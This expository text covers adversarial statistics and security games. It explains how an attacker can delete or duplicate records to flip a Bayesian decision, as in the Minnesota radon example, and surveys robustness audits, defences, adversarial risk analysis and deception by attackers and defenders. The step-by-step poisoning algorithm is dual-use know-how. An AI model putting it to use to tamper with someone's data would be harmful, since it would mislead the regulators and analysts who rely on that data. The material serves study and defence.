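Action A is the defender's unique best choice exactly when every gap has a negative average under the posterior. The attacker picks a safety margin γ and tries to make each average equal −γ. If the squared distance between the averages and this target is below γ², each average is within γ of −γ and is therefore negative.

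For the server, action A is leaving it running, and the only alternative is shutting it down. If p is the probability of an attack after an alarm, the gap is 90p − 10(1 − p), or 100p − 10, in thousands of dollars. On the clean log the gap averages about 4, and the attacker has to push it below zero.

To do so, the attacker needs to know how much each record matters. For any quantity h that depends on the unknowns, the rate at which its posterior average changes with the weight of record i is

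Cov(h(θ), log p(Xᵢ | θ)),

the covariance, under the current posterior, between h and the log-probability of the record. An attacker can estimate this from a sample of plausible values of θ. If the values that make h large also tend to make record i probable, the record is holding h up, and deleting it will bring h down.

The server log is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose the operator's prior is so weak that the posterior average of p is the share of alarms that were real. The covariance between p and the log-probability of a real alarm is then 98/114², or 0.0075, so deleting one real alarm should lower the gap by about 0.75. At that rate six deletions are enough, which is correct. Copying a false alarm should lower the gap by only 0.12, so 33 copies should be enough, but the attacker actually needs 47 because each copy lengthens the log and so reduces the effect of the next. The covariance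 gives the effect of a small change from the current weights, so the attacker has to recalculate it as the weights change.

The main algorithm therefore works in small steps. It starts with every weight at 1 and allows fractional weights until the end. At each step it draws a sample from the defender's current posterior, estimates the covariances and moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the distance to the target. If the new weights exceed the budget, it replaces them with the nearest set within it. Because the new weights change the posterior, it then draws a new sample, and it continues until further steps gain little. Finally, it rounds every weight to a whole number. If the budget cannot cover all the changes that rounding requires, it gives priority to the weights whose changes have the largest fractional parts. Sampling takes most of the computing time, and the algorithm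 saves some of it by starting each sampling run where the last one ended.

Naveiro and colleagues compared this with a method that ranks the records once, on the clean data, and changes the top B. In a simulated regression with 200 records and two related causes, the attacker tried to move the estimated effect of the first cause from about 2 to zero. The single ranking became outdated as the posterior moved, and changes beyond a certain number achieved little. The step-by-step methods reached zero with 100 changes, a deliberately large budget, but also moved the other cause's estimated effect from −0.8 to 0.7, which an alert analyst might find strange. A complete target that held everything else in place reduced this side effect, keeping the other estimate near −0.6, but the first effect fell only to 0.5.

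The same method can reduce the defender's confidence in an estimate. In the simulation, 100 changes raised the posterior variance of the first effect from 0.014 to between 0.22 and 0.28, while the posterior mean stayed within about 0.15 of its value on the unaltered data. This would matter to a defender who acts only on effects clearly different from zero.

### Seven homes in Minnesota

The main test of an attack on a decision uses a survey of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, in 919 homes across Minnesota's 85 counties. A regulator must decide whether to require work to reduce radon in a new Lake County home before anyone has measured the level there. The work costs 2,000. Each unit of radon in the basement adds 700 to the health cost, which is capped at 50,000. With the unaltered data, the expected health cost is about 2,188, so the regulator should require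 the work. A developer who wants to avoid the work can delete homes from the survey, but only homes in other counties.

Deleting seven homes from the data lowers the expected health cost to about 1,976, which makes doing nothing the Bayes action. With six deletions, the two actions have the same expected cost.

Homes elsewhere matter because the model uses partial pooling, which lets counties borrow information from each other. Some counties have few measured homes, and their own averages are unreliable. The model therefore fits a statewide line that predicts a county's radon from the uranium in its soil, and places each county between its own average and the line. If the model's other quantities are known, the weight on a county's own average is

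n / (n + σ²/τ²),

where n is the number of homes measured there, σ² is the variance among homes within a county and τ² is the variance of counties around the line. The smaller n is, the more the estimate depends on homes in other counties. An attacker who lowers the line at Lake County's uranium level lowers the estimate for Lake County too.

The deletions also work through σ². The model describes the logarithm of radon, so the average level of radon depends on the spread as well as the centre. Ignoring the cap, the expected health cost is

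700 × exp(m + σ²/2),

where m is the predicted log level for the home. A wide spread means that a few homes have very high radon, and these raise the average. Making homes look more alike therefore lowers the expected cost, even if the typical home stays the same. By Naveiro and colleagues' calculation, the fall in Lake County's predicted level took about 173 off the expected cost and the smaller spread another 46. The two figures add up to slightly more than the actual fall of 212 because the calculation uses the average value of each unknown.

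The seven homes are in five counties. Two of the homes, both in Carver County, had low radon, and deleting them raised the expected cost there. Removing low readings can still help an attacker who wants a low estimate, because unusually low readings also widen the spread. Someone who checked for tampering by looking for missing high readings would overlook these two.

### Twenty sites on the Meuse

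The other real dataset has 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. The analysis tests whether land that floods often has more zinc, a result that could justify limits on building. The model includes elevation, distance from the river, organic matter and a term that lets nearby sites have similar zinc levels. On the clean data, the estimated effect of frequent flooding is 0.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.18 to 0.66. After the attacker deletes 20 sites, the estimate falls to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30.

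Scoring each site by how strongly it supports the flooding effect and deleting the top 20 lowers the effect only to 0.27 and leaves the whole interval above zero. The algorithm deleted only eight of those 20 sites. It removed both frequently and rarely flooded sites all along the river, because the model can attribute high zinc to flooding, to the other measurements or to location, and each deletion changes how much it attributes to each.

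This result is weaker than the radon one. The attacker had to remove 13 percent of the data, compared with less than 1 percent of the homes in the radon attack, and the figures come from one of the most effective runs. The attack also left the regulator unsure about flooding but did not persuade it that flooding was harmless.

### How much the attacker needs

The radon attack needed only seven deletions, partly because the decision was close. Naveiro and colleagues picked Lake County because the margin was small before the attack, and a 9 percent fall in the expected cost was enough to reverse the decision. Seven deletions may not be typical of the survey's other counties.

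The attacker also knew the data, the prior, the likelihood (the part of the model that gives the probability of the data for given values of the unknowns) and the regulator's costs. Of these, knowing the prior matters least. Carreau and colleagues computed attacks on the Boston data under three different priors and tried each attack against all three. The attackers still had the full dataset and the correct likelihood. Every combination cut the estimated effect of rooms from above 3 to between 0.5 and 0.9. With a much stronger prior, the estimate fell only to about 1.4 to 1.6. But that prior was centred on 3.0, close to the estimate from unaltered data, so the defender already knew roughly the right answer. A strong prior centred on a wrong value would make it just as hard for unaltered data to correct the estimate.

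Noise in the data also helps the attacker. In simulations with 100 records, ten changes cut a slope of 0.3 to about 0.05 when the noise was large, but had almost no effect when the points lay close to a line. Scattered data include points that pull the fitted line in many directions, and the attacker can choose among them.

The search is not guaranteed to find the best attack. Targeting a few averages loses the convexity of the earlier method, so Naveiro and colleagues can prove only that the fractional weights approach a stationary point, where no small permitted change would help. The proof also requires exact, independent samples, with more of them as the search goes on, but the radon and Meuse tests used approximate samples. Rounding the weights can make the attack less accurate still, and in some runs it moved the estimate past its target.

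These gaps matter more to a defender than to an attacker. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by recomputing the posterior without the deleted records. But if the search finds no successful attack that deletes ten or fewer records, one may still exist.

### The same search as an audit

A defender can run the search on its own data to see how few records its decision rests on, which is six for the server log. Statisticians had already asked this question without an attacker in mind. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) examined whether the conclusions of economics papers would hold if a little data were lost, since surveys always miss some people and policies apply to populations that differ from the one studied. Their method estimates the influence of each record from a single analysis, adds up the largest influences and then reruns the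 analysis once without those records to confirm the change. In the Mexican loan data, removing one household out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the average effect. Removing less than 1 percent of the data also reversed some results of a well-known study of Medicaid in Oregon. Other results held even when 5 or 10 percent of the data was removed.

More data does not necessarily protect a conclusion against the removal of a small share of the records. Suppose a million measurements follow a bell curve with an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. The average is 20 standard errors above zero, so it is clearly positive by the usual test. But the top 1 percent of the measurements average about 2.7, and without them the overall average is −0.007. The standard error shrinks as data accumulate, but dropping the top 1 percent still lowers the average by the same amount. Whether the conclusion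 survives therefore depends on the size of the average relative to the spread of the data. The problem can occur without extreme values or a wrong model, and Broderick and colleagues found that trimming outliers did not always reduce it. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) makes the similar point that protection against gross outliers does not guarantee that a conclusion will hold elsewhere.

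Rankings of AI models can be just as fragile. On the website Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two models' answers. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing two votes, 0.003 percent of the total, changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the new leader had lost to a much lower-ranked model.

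Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal*, extended the audit to Bayesian models that rely on sampling. Trying every way of dropping 0.1 percent of the loan records would take about 10⁴⁸ years, so they too estimate influence from one analysis. The estimates were accurate for simple regressions but less reliable for models with many linked groups, the type used for the radon survey. When the attacker can only delete records and targets a single average, this audit is essentially the one-off ranking that did poorly in Naveiro and colleagues' tests. An auditor looking for the worst case in such models should therefore recalculate influence while removing records.

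These methods can all show that a conclusion is fragile, but none can certify that it is safe. ACRE, described in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025), can do both for ordinary least-squares regression, the most common way of fitting a line. It calculates upper and lower limits on how far removing k records could move a result, with no assumptions about the data. When the limits are close together, the defender knows how much tampering the result can withstand.

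### Defences

The usual defence against poisoned data is to discard points that fit the model badly. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) tested three leading methods and found that they fail when the attacker keeps the poisoned points close to the clean ones. Enough such points distort the fitted model so much that clean points can have larger errors than poisoned ones. The paper's defence, BayesClean, rejects points that fall outside an interval around the average prediction of a Bayesian regression, and can be used without knowing in advance how many points are poisoned.

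No filter can restore records that an attacker has deleted. After the radon attack, the regulator's 912 remaining measurements are all genuine and accurate. To detect the tampering, the regulator would need information from outside the dataset, such as a separate count of the homes surveyed.

Some Bayesian defences include a model of the attacker. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) simulates the attacker's choices using adversarial risk analysis, which treats the attacker's aims and beliefs as uncertain. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) represents the attacker as a channel, a rule that gives the probability of a true input being changed into each possible altered input. The defender sees the altered input, works out which true inputs could have produced it and averages its predictions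 over them.

For example, suppose the operator's log is accurate but an intruder now silences half of all alarms, real or false. Over 1,000 nights like those in the log, 943 would be silent, and attacks would occur on 12 of those. The chance of an attack on a silent night therefore rises from 0.5 percent to 1.3 percent. The operator can still leave the server on because the chance is below the 10 percent threshold, but an operator with a 1 percent threshold should shut it down.

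The defender can also prepare by training on simulated attacks. Standard adversarial training uses the worst attack found for each example. Arce and colleagues instead train on a range of possible attacks, and in their experiments this could also protect against types of attack not included in training.

Both of these frameworks deal with inputs altered at prediction time, and the channel method explicitly assumes clean training data. In the server example, the correction for silenced alarms relies on an estimate, taken from the log, of how often attacks and alarms occur together. If the attacker has already deleted six real alarms from the log, that estimate will be wrong. Naveiro and colleagues suggest extending these defences to poisoning, using attacks like their own to model the attacker. The defender would then have to consider every dataset the attacker could have started with, including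 records that have since been deleted, as well as what a single altered input might have been.

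## Defenders who must guess what the attacker wants

In the first server example, the operator knew what an intruder stood to gain or lose. Real defenders rarely know this because attackers hide it, so defenders have to work with probabilities. In Bayesian games, these probabilities come from a prior that both sides share. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) sets out an alternative method for advising only one side, using only that side's probabilities.

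### Should the operator hire a guard?

Suppose the operator can hire a guard (an analyst who watches the server overnight), and the attacker can see whether the guard is there. An attack succeeds with probability 0.8 without a guard and 0.2 with one. A successful attack costs the operator 100, and the guard costs 55. Attempting an attack costs the attacker 1. The operator doesn't know what success is worth to the attacker and considers every value from 0 to 10 equally likely.

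Because the attacker moves second, the operator can work backwards. For each possible defence, adversarial risk analysis has the operator do the following:

1. Draw a possible attacker at random, with particular gains and particular beliefs about the chance of success.
2. Find that attacker's best response to the defence.
3. Repeat many times. The share of draws in which an attack is the best response is the forecast probability of that attack.

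The operator then picks the defence d with the highest expected utility,

Σ p(a | d) × u(d, a),

where the sum runs over the possible attacks a, p(a | d) is the forecast and u(d, a) is the operator's own expected utility if the attacker responds to d with a.

An attacker whose gain is 3 expects 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4 from attacking an unguarded server and 0.2 × 3 − 1 = −0.4 from attacking a guarded one, so the guard deters this attacker. An attacker whose gain is 7 attacks either way. Attacking is worthwhile for gains above 1.25 (87.5 percent of the draws) if the server is unguarded and above 5 (half of the draws) if it is guarded.

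| | Probability of attack | Expected loss from attacks | Cost of guard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0.875 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Guard | 0.5 | 10 | 55 | 65 |
| Guard, ignoring deterrence | 0.875 | 17.5 | 55 | 72.5 |

The operator should hire the guard, but only because the guard deters some attackers. An operator who assumed that the attack rate would stay the same as on unguarded nights would turn the guard down. Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, criticise conventional risk analysis for this kind of error, since it cannot represent an opponent who responds to the defender's choices.

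The attacker's beliefs can matter as much as their aims. Suppose the attacker may misjudge the guard, and the operator thinks they are equally likely to put the chance of beating the guard at 0.1 or at 0.3. Attackers who believe 0.1 never attack, and those who believe 0.3 attack two-thirds of the time, so the probability of attack is one-third. An operator who used the average belief, which is still 0.2, would wrongly forecast one-half.

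*Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games* (Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) shows how much a defender can miss by relying on a single estimate. In its example, the defender is an organisation choosing among ten levels of security, 0 to 9, to protect a business worth €7 million. Each level costs €50,000 more than the one below. An attack succeeds half the time at level 0, 5 percent of the time at level 8 and 1 percent of the time at level 9. The attacker makes €1.97 million from a success, loses €0.53 million from a failure and enjoys risk. If the defender knows exactly how much the attacker enjoys risk, the equilibrium is level 8, the cheapest level at which an attack isn't worthwhile.

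Ekin and colleagues then varied the attacker's taste for risk and estimates of success 10,000 times. Level 9 was the best choice in 42 percent of cases, and level 8 in only 25 percent. Level 9 is also the best choice under adversarial risk analysis, which accounts for this uncertainty from the start. With the estimates of success at their average values, an attacker whose taste for risk is about 15 percent stronger than assumed would attack a defender who chose level 8, and roughly 42 percent of the attackers considered have a taste for risk at least that strong. If an attack has a 42 percent chance of happening and succeeds one time in 20, it costs the defender about €147,000 on average, nearly three times the price of the extra level.

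### When the shared prior matters

In a Bayesian game, both sides start from the same prior over everyone's types, and each then updates on its own type. Their beliefs can differ only because they have different information. The prior is common knowledge, so each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

This assumption changes nothing when the attacker can see the guard. A Bayesian game whose attacker types have gains spread evenly from 0 to 10 gives the same totals of 65 and 70. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) shows that the two methods agree whenever the attacker sees the defence before choosing an attack. Such an attacker doesn't need to know what the defender believes, so it doesn't matter whether the defender's prior is shared.

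The methods can disagree when the attacker can't see the defence. Suppose the guard now costs 50 and is hidden, so the attacker has to guess whether the guard is there. The guard prevents a loss of 60 if there is an attack, so hiring the guard is worthwhile if the probability of attack is above 50/60, or 83.3 percent. In the equilibrium of the Bayesian game, the operator hires the guard one night in three. The attacker then expects to succeed 60 percent of the time and attacks if the gain is above 1.67, which puts the probability of attack exactly at that 83.3 percent threshold.

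The attacker needs to know what the guard costs and what the operator believes about the attacker's gains to work out the figure of one night in three. If the attacker thinks the guard still costs 55, they will expect the operator never to hire one, because the probability of attack would have to exceed 91.7 percent and can't go above 87.5. They will therefore attack with probability 87.5 percent. An operator who suspects this mistake should hire the guard every night, which reduces the average loss from 70 to 67.5. The operator's suspicion can be included in an adversarial risk analysis but not in the equilibrium calculation.

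Economists have long argued about the common prior. *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) notes that Leonard Savage, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, accepted that two reasonable people could draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Robert Aumann generally supports the assumption but concedes that it doesn't follow from Bayesian reasoning alone. Game theory doesn't always need it. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) proves that equilibria exist in a wide class of games where the players' beliefs are inconsistent. But in any such equilibrium, each side's strategy is still a best response to the other's actual strategy, which a defender facing a new attacker has little basis for assuming. According to Joshi and colleagues, earlier methods for dropping the common prior haven't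 caught on.

The shared prior also takes more work to specify. For a basic game with n players who move at the same time, Joshi and colleagues count n(n − 1) probability distributions for the Bayesian game and n − 1 for adversarial risk analysis. With five players, the counts are 20 and 4.

### Where the guessing stops

To forecast an attack on a server that may have a hidden guard, the operator has to guess what the attacker expects the operator to do. The attacker may be guessing about the operator in the same way, and this guessing can continue indefinitely. A common approach is to classify players by their level of reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player responds to a level-1 opponent, and so on.

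For the hidden guard at a price of 50, suppose a level-0 operator tosses a coin.

| Player | Expects | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 attacker | a guard half the time | attacks with probability 0.8 |
| Level-2 operator | attack probability of 0.8 | no guard |
| Level-3 attacker | no guard | attacks with probability 0.875 |
| Level-4 operator | attack probability of 0.875 | guard |
| Level-5 attacker | a guard | attacks with probability 0.5 |
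| Level-6 operator | attack probability of 0.5 | no guard |

Thinking further ahead doesn't bring the operator closer to a correct answer, because the answer keeps switching. The operator needs to be exactly one level above the attacker. A level-4 operator who meets a level-5 attacker pays for the guard and loses 60 on average, but would have lost only 40 by leaving the server unguarded.

Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely reasoned beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. They suggest adding levels of reasoning until the defender has no more information to use, and then treating all answers as equally likely. If the operator has no idea how likely the attacker thinks a guard is, and so treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the forecast is 76.9 percent and the operator shouldn't hire the guard. The operator can also spread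 the forecast over several kinds of attacker. With equal weights on the three attackers in the table, the forecast is 72.5 percent and the operator still shouldn't hire the guard.

These calculations become slow when there are many possible defences and attacks, because the operator has to simulate the attacker's problem again for each defence. Ekin and colleagues use augmented probability simulation, which estimates expected utilities and searches for the best choice at the same time. It takes a random walk through combinations of defences, attacks and outcomes, and visits each defence in proportion to its expected utility, so the best defence is the one it visits most often.

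In the visible-guard example, if utility is 200 minus the loss, the expected utilities are 135 with the guard and 130 without. The walk would spend 51 percent of its time on the guard, so a short run could not reliably show which choice is better. Simulating 50 independent outcomes at each step and multiplying their utilities raises the two expected utilities to the 50th power, which increases the guard's share to 87 percent. In a test game where both sides chose how much to invest, Ekin and colleagues found that ordinary simulation was faster when a rough answer was enough. For an answer ten times as precise, ordinary simulation took 13.5 seconds and the new method took 2.5.

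*Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (Camacho, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2025) extends the method to games with several stages, simultaneous moves and continuous choices, and illustrates it with a disinformation war. This gives a general answer to the question Ross Shachter posed in 1986 of how to solve decision diagrams with more than one decision-maker. However, faster computation doesn't settle how deeply the attacker reasons. The paper's scheme allows higher levels, but Camacho and colleagues fix the defender at level 2, so the attacker in their analysis treats the defender as non-strategic.

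### Posing as a different attacker

Some defenders learn about the attacker as they go. In *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025), for instance, the defender places decoy machines and updates its probabilities over attacker types based on the events it observes. This kind of learning gives an attacker a reason to behave like a different type.

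Suppose the guard is visible again and costs 50, and the operator forecasts attacks only from their past frequency. The log records attacks on 70 of the last 80 nights, so the operator keeps the guard. An attacker who would gain 8 from a success makes 0.6 on average by attacking a guarded server and 5.4 by attacking an unguarded one. If this attacker stays away for five nights, the forecast falls to 70 in 85, or 82.4 percent, and the operator dismisses the guard. The attacker gives up an average of 3 over those five nights, but then makes 4.8 more on the first unguarded night than on a guarded one.

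An operator who asked why the attacks had stopped would keep the guard. An attacker's staying away from a guarded server suggests that the attacker would gain less than 5, and three-quarters of attackers with gains between 0 and 5 would attack if the guard left. The expected loss without a guard would be 60, more than the guard costs.

A defender who asks why an attacker behaves as it does may still be fooled, because an attacker can copy another type exactly. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a ranger who patrols one of two areas while a poacher raids one of them. The poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B, depending on black-market prices. Either type loses 1 if caught. A successful raid on area 1 is worth 3 to type A and 1 to type B, and a successful raid on area 2 is worth 1/3 to type A and 1 to type B. The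 ranger loses 1 if a raid succeeds, and gains 1 for catching the poacher in area 1 or 0.99 in area 2.

Against a known type A, the ranger should patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time. Both areas are then worth 0 to the poacher, who raids area 1 (the ranger could break the tie that way with a tiny change in the patrols), and the ranger gets 0.5. Against a known type B, the ranger should divide the patrols equally and gets 0. A ranger who learns the type by watching how the poacher responds to different patrols can be fooled. If type A always responds as type B would, the ranger divides the patrols equally, so type A makes 1 on average in area 1 instead of 0, and the ranger gets 0 against both types.

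The ranger can prevent this by accepting a slightly worse result against type B. When the poacher seems to be type B, the ranger patrols area 1 just over half the time, so a real type B prefers area 2 and the ranger gets −0.005. A type A who wants to keep pretending to be type B must also raid area 2, where they now lose 1/3 on average. Type A does better by being honest, and the ranger's average over the two types rises from 0 to just under 0.25.

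Gan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a policy of this kind that is even meaningfully close to the best in every case. They do find an efficient method for a version in which the defender may randomise between strategies for each type and must make honesty the attacker's best choice. A companion paper by Gan, Guo and colleagues, *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019), shows that the attacker's false responses normally lead a defender who ignores deception to the maximin strategy, the one with the best worst case. The defender could have computed that strategy without learning anything about the attacker.

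### Shaping what the attacker believes

The defender can exploit the attacker's uncertainty too. If the operator could fake a guard convincingly and at no cost, only half of the possible attackers would attack, and the expected loss would be 40, compared with 65 with a real guard. If the attacker knew the guard was fake, the loss would be 70.

*Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) also has the defender deceive the attacker. The defender sometimes spends resources on a decoy, which is part of its best strategy even though the spending seems wasteful. At the decisive moment, the attacker assigns probabilities of 53 and 47 percent to the defender's two types and sees both targets as equally good.

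*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) studies a defender who knows only the distribution of the attacker's beliefs. The attacker is already somewhere in a network and moves from machine to machine towards a target. The defender chooses a few points to protect, and the attacker fails if it reaches one of them. The defender visits at random times, and the attacker can move only until the next visit. At the rates in the experiments, the chance of completing n steps is (2/3)ⁿ, so the attacker completes a two-step route 44 percent of the time and a five-step route 13 percent of the time.

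The model compares three kinds of attacker. One sees exactly which points are protected, one treats every placement as equally likely, and one has beliefs that the defender has influenced with planted clues. The defender doesn't know exactly what the third attacker believes, but does know the distribution of beliefs that the clues produce. The defender draws many beliefs from this distribution, finds the attacker's best route under each, and chooses the placement that gives the attacker the lowest average success rate over those routes. For any one placement, 738 draws are enough to estimate that average to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence.

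Kouam and Rass prove that this placement does at least as well, on average, as the best placement against a fully informed attacker does in its worst case. The placement for a fully informed attacker limits the attacker's success on every route, including those a misinformed attacker would choose, so a placement designed for the misinformed attacker's beliefs can only match or improve on it. The proof assumes that the attacker's beliefs follow the distribution. If the attacker ignores the planted clues and finds the protected points, the placement designed for mistaken beliefs can do worse than the one designed for a fully informed attacker.

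How much the attacker's beliefs matter depends on the network. In the attack graph for the MiR100, a mobile factory robot, most routes pass through a few points, and the best placements are the same against all three attackers. With five protected points, the attacker succeeds 2.5 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent if the defender protects points along the shortest routes. Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable test network, has many alternative routes, and the best placements differ between the three attackers. Protecting five points chosen this way reduces the attacker's success to 9 percent, compared with 27.5 percent for points along the shortest routes. Using the placement for a fully informed attacker against one with uncertain beliefs made the defence worse. These figures assume that sensors never miss an attacker, and the defender learns nothing between visits.

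### Elicited guesses and common knowledge

The main objection to adversarial risk analysis predates the method. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) explored what would follow from treating an opponent's move as another uncertain event. John Harsanyi, who had introduced Bayesian games, replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that rejecting game theory's solutions meant "throwing away an important piece of information", namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He argued that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect each other to be fully rational.

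Adversarial risk analysis keeps some of this information, because each simulated attacker chooses rationally. If a better guard cut the chance of success to 8 percent, an attack wouldn't be worthwhile even for a gain of 10, so no simulated attacker would attack and the forecast would be zero. But the method doesn't assume that the attacker correctly predicts the defender.

The forecast, which Ekin and colleagues call "the most contentious element" of the analysis, still depends on the defender's guesses about the attacker. Some guesses matter much more than others. In the visible-guard example at the original price of 55, raising the largest possible gain from 10 to 20 raises both totals by 5, to 75 without the guard and 70 with it, so the guard is still worthwhile. But if the operator allows a one-in-ten chance that nobody wants to attack at all, the totals become 63 without the guard and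 64 with it, and the guard is no longer worthwhile.

Supporters of the method reply that equilibrium analysis also depends on guesses, but treats them as facts that both sides know. Banks and colleagues point out that attackers in security and counterterrorism conceal the information that this assumption of common knowledge requires both sides to share. They also complain that game theory tends to recommend pessimistic and expensive defences, though in Ekin and colleagues' example the equilibrium was the cheaper choice and adversarial risk analysis the more cautious one. Banks and colleagues don't regard any of their criticisms as decisive.

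A defender who finds Harsanyi's argument partly convincing can give some weight to an attacker who plays the equilibrium and the rest to attackers who reason less deeply. Ekin and colleagues also recommend testing how the decision changes as the guesses about the attacker vary. The guard's decision reverses once the chance that nobody wants to attack passes 8.3 percent. The operator would therefore learn more from investigating whether anyone is interested in the server than from refining the estimate of what a success is worth.

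## Attackers who make mistakes

Adversarial risk analysis allows for an attacker whose aims and beliefs are unknown, but each simulated attacker still picks the option that looks best. Real people misjudge odds, overlook options and get careless. A defender who plans only for a perfect attacker may leave a target exposed because no sensible attacker would choose it. A careless attacker might choose it, and so might do more damage than a more capable one.

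Most work on this problem uses Stackelberg security games. The defender has a few guards and many targets, and commits to how often to guard each one. The attacker sees these frequencies, but not where the guards are on a given night, and picks one target. Security agencies have used such games to schedule patrols, including at Los Angeles International Airport.

### A tie between two gates

Suppose one guard protects three gates. A successful attack is worth 6 to the attacker at gate A, 3 at gate B and 1 at gate C, and an attacker who meets the guard gets nothing. The defender loses 3 if an attack succeeds at A, 7.5 at B and nothing at C. The guard spends two-thirds of the time at A and one-third at B.

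| | Gate A | Gate B | Gate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard's share of time | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Average value to the attacker | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Average loss to the defender if attacked | 1 | 5 | 0 |

This is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender's best commitment against an attacker who always chooses the most valuable target and breaks ties in the defender's favour. Under this tie-breaking rule, the attacker chooses A and the defender expects a loss of 1. Guarding A more would make the attacker switch to B, and guarding it less would increase the loss at A.

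The convention favors the defender. Its standard justification is that the defender can break the tie with a tiny change in the patrols, as the ranger did with the poacher in the previous section. Moving one percentage point of the guard's time from A to B makes A worth 2.06 to the attacker and B worth 1.97, and raises the defender's loss at A only to 1.03. This works if the attacker notices a difference of 0.09 and acts on it. An attacker who sees the two gates as equally good and tosses a coin inflicts an average loss of 3.

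Ties like this are common. A defender who keeps adding protection to one target should stop just before the attacker prefers another, when the two are equally attractive to the attacker. The tie does no harm if the defender would lose the same amount from an attack on either target, as when the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. It matters here because the defender cares much more about B than the attacker does.

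### Better options more often

Quantal response replaces the perfect attacker with one who chooses better options more often, but not always. If Uᵢ is the average value of target i to the attacker, the probability of an attack on it is

exp(λUᵢ) / (exp(λU₁) + exp(λU₂) + … + exp(λUₙ)).

The attacker chooses at random when λ = 0 and approaches a best response as λ grows. For the three gates at λ = 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 7.39 and 2.72, so the probabilities are about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. Under this rule, the attacker makes large mistakes less often than small ones. Tied targets get equal probabilities however large λ is, so even a nearly perfect attacker of this type doesn't break ties in the defender's favour.

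A quantal Stackelberg equilibrium is the defender's best commitment against an attacker who follows this rule. The table compares it with the strong Stackelberg commitment in the three-gate example.

| λ | Loss with the strong Stackelberg commitment | Loss with the best commitment for that λ | Guard's time at A in the best commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2.07 | 1.39 | 1% |
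| 1 | 2.53 | 1.71 | 47% |
| 5 | 2.99 | 1.32 | 58% |
| 50 | 3.00 | 1.05 | 65% |

Against a defender who knows λ, the most damaging attacker is moderately confused, with λ at about 0.7, because it avoids worthless targets but responds too weakly to differences in value for the defender to steer it easily. A random attacker wastes a third of all attacks on C, and the guard can stay at B, where a success would hurt most. To make an attacker choose A over B nine times in ten, the defender has to make A more valuable than B by 2.2/λ. For a nearly perfect attacker with λ = 50, that difference is only 0.04, and the defender gives up almost nothing to create it. At λ = 1 it is 2.2, and the guard has to leave A open more than half the time.

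A defender can also lose heavily by ignoring an action that a rational attacker would never take. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the attacker gets 1 from one action and 0.9 from another, whatever the defender does. Defence A gives the defender 1.1 against the first action and −99 against the second, while defence B gives 0.9 and 100. A defender who ignores the second action therefore picks A. With λ at 7.6, a value the paper takes from experiments with people, the attacker would take the second action about 32 percent of the time, so the defender would lose about 31 on average with A and gain about 32 with B.

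The paper's main point is that an attacker's mistakes also reveal how much more it values one option than another. A perfect attacker's choice reveals only which option is best. If a quantal attacker chooses A twice as often as B, A must be worth 0.69/λ more to it. The defender must already know λ to use this, because the same choices could come from a careful attacker with small stakes or a careless one with large stakes. λ has meaning only relative to the units of the payoffs, because multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten.

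### What people pay attention to

Quantal response adds noise to an attacker who otherwise weighs rewards and risks correctly. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, instead changes the weighing. Losses hurt more than equal gains please, and people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. In the version that Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, applied to attackers, a gain of C feels like C^0.88 and a loss of C feels like −2.25 × C^0.88. A probability x feels like

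π(x) = x^γ / (x^γ + (1 − x)^γ)^(1/γ),

with γ at 0.64. A 20 percent chance then counts as 26 percent, and an 80 percent chance as 63 percent. The attacker chooses the target with the highest "prospect", the sum of the distorted values weighted by the distorted probabilities.

*Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias* (Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2019) uses these distortions against the attacker and applies the approach to police patrol hours. In a small example, the attacker prefers an action worth 2.3 to one worth 2.5, because the first feels like 2.07 and the second like 1.86.

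A third model drops the calculation of averages altogether. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, put a "subjective utility" into the quantal response formula:

w₁ × (chance of a guard) + w₂ × (reward) + w₃ × (penalty).

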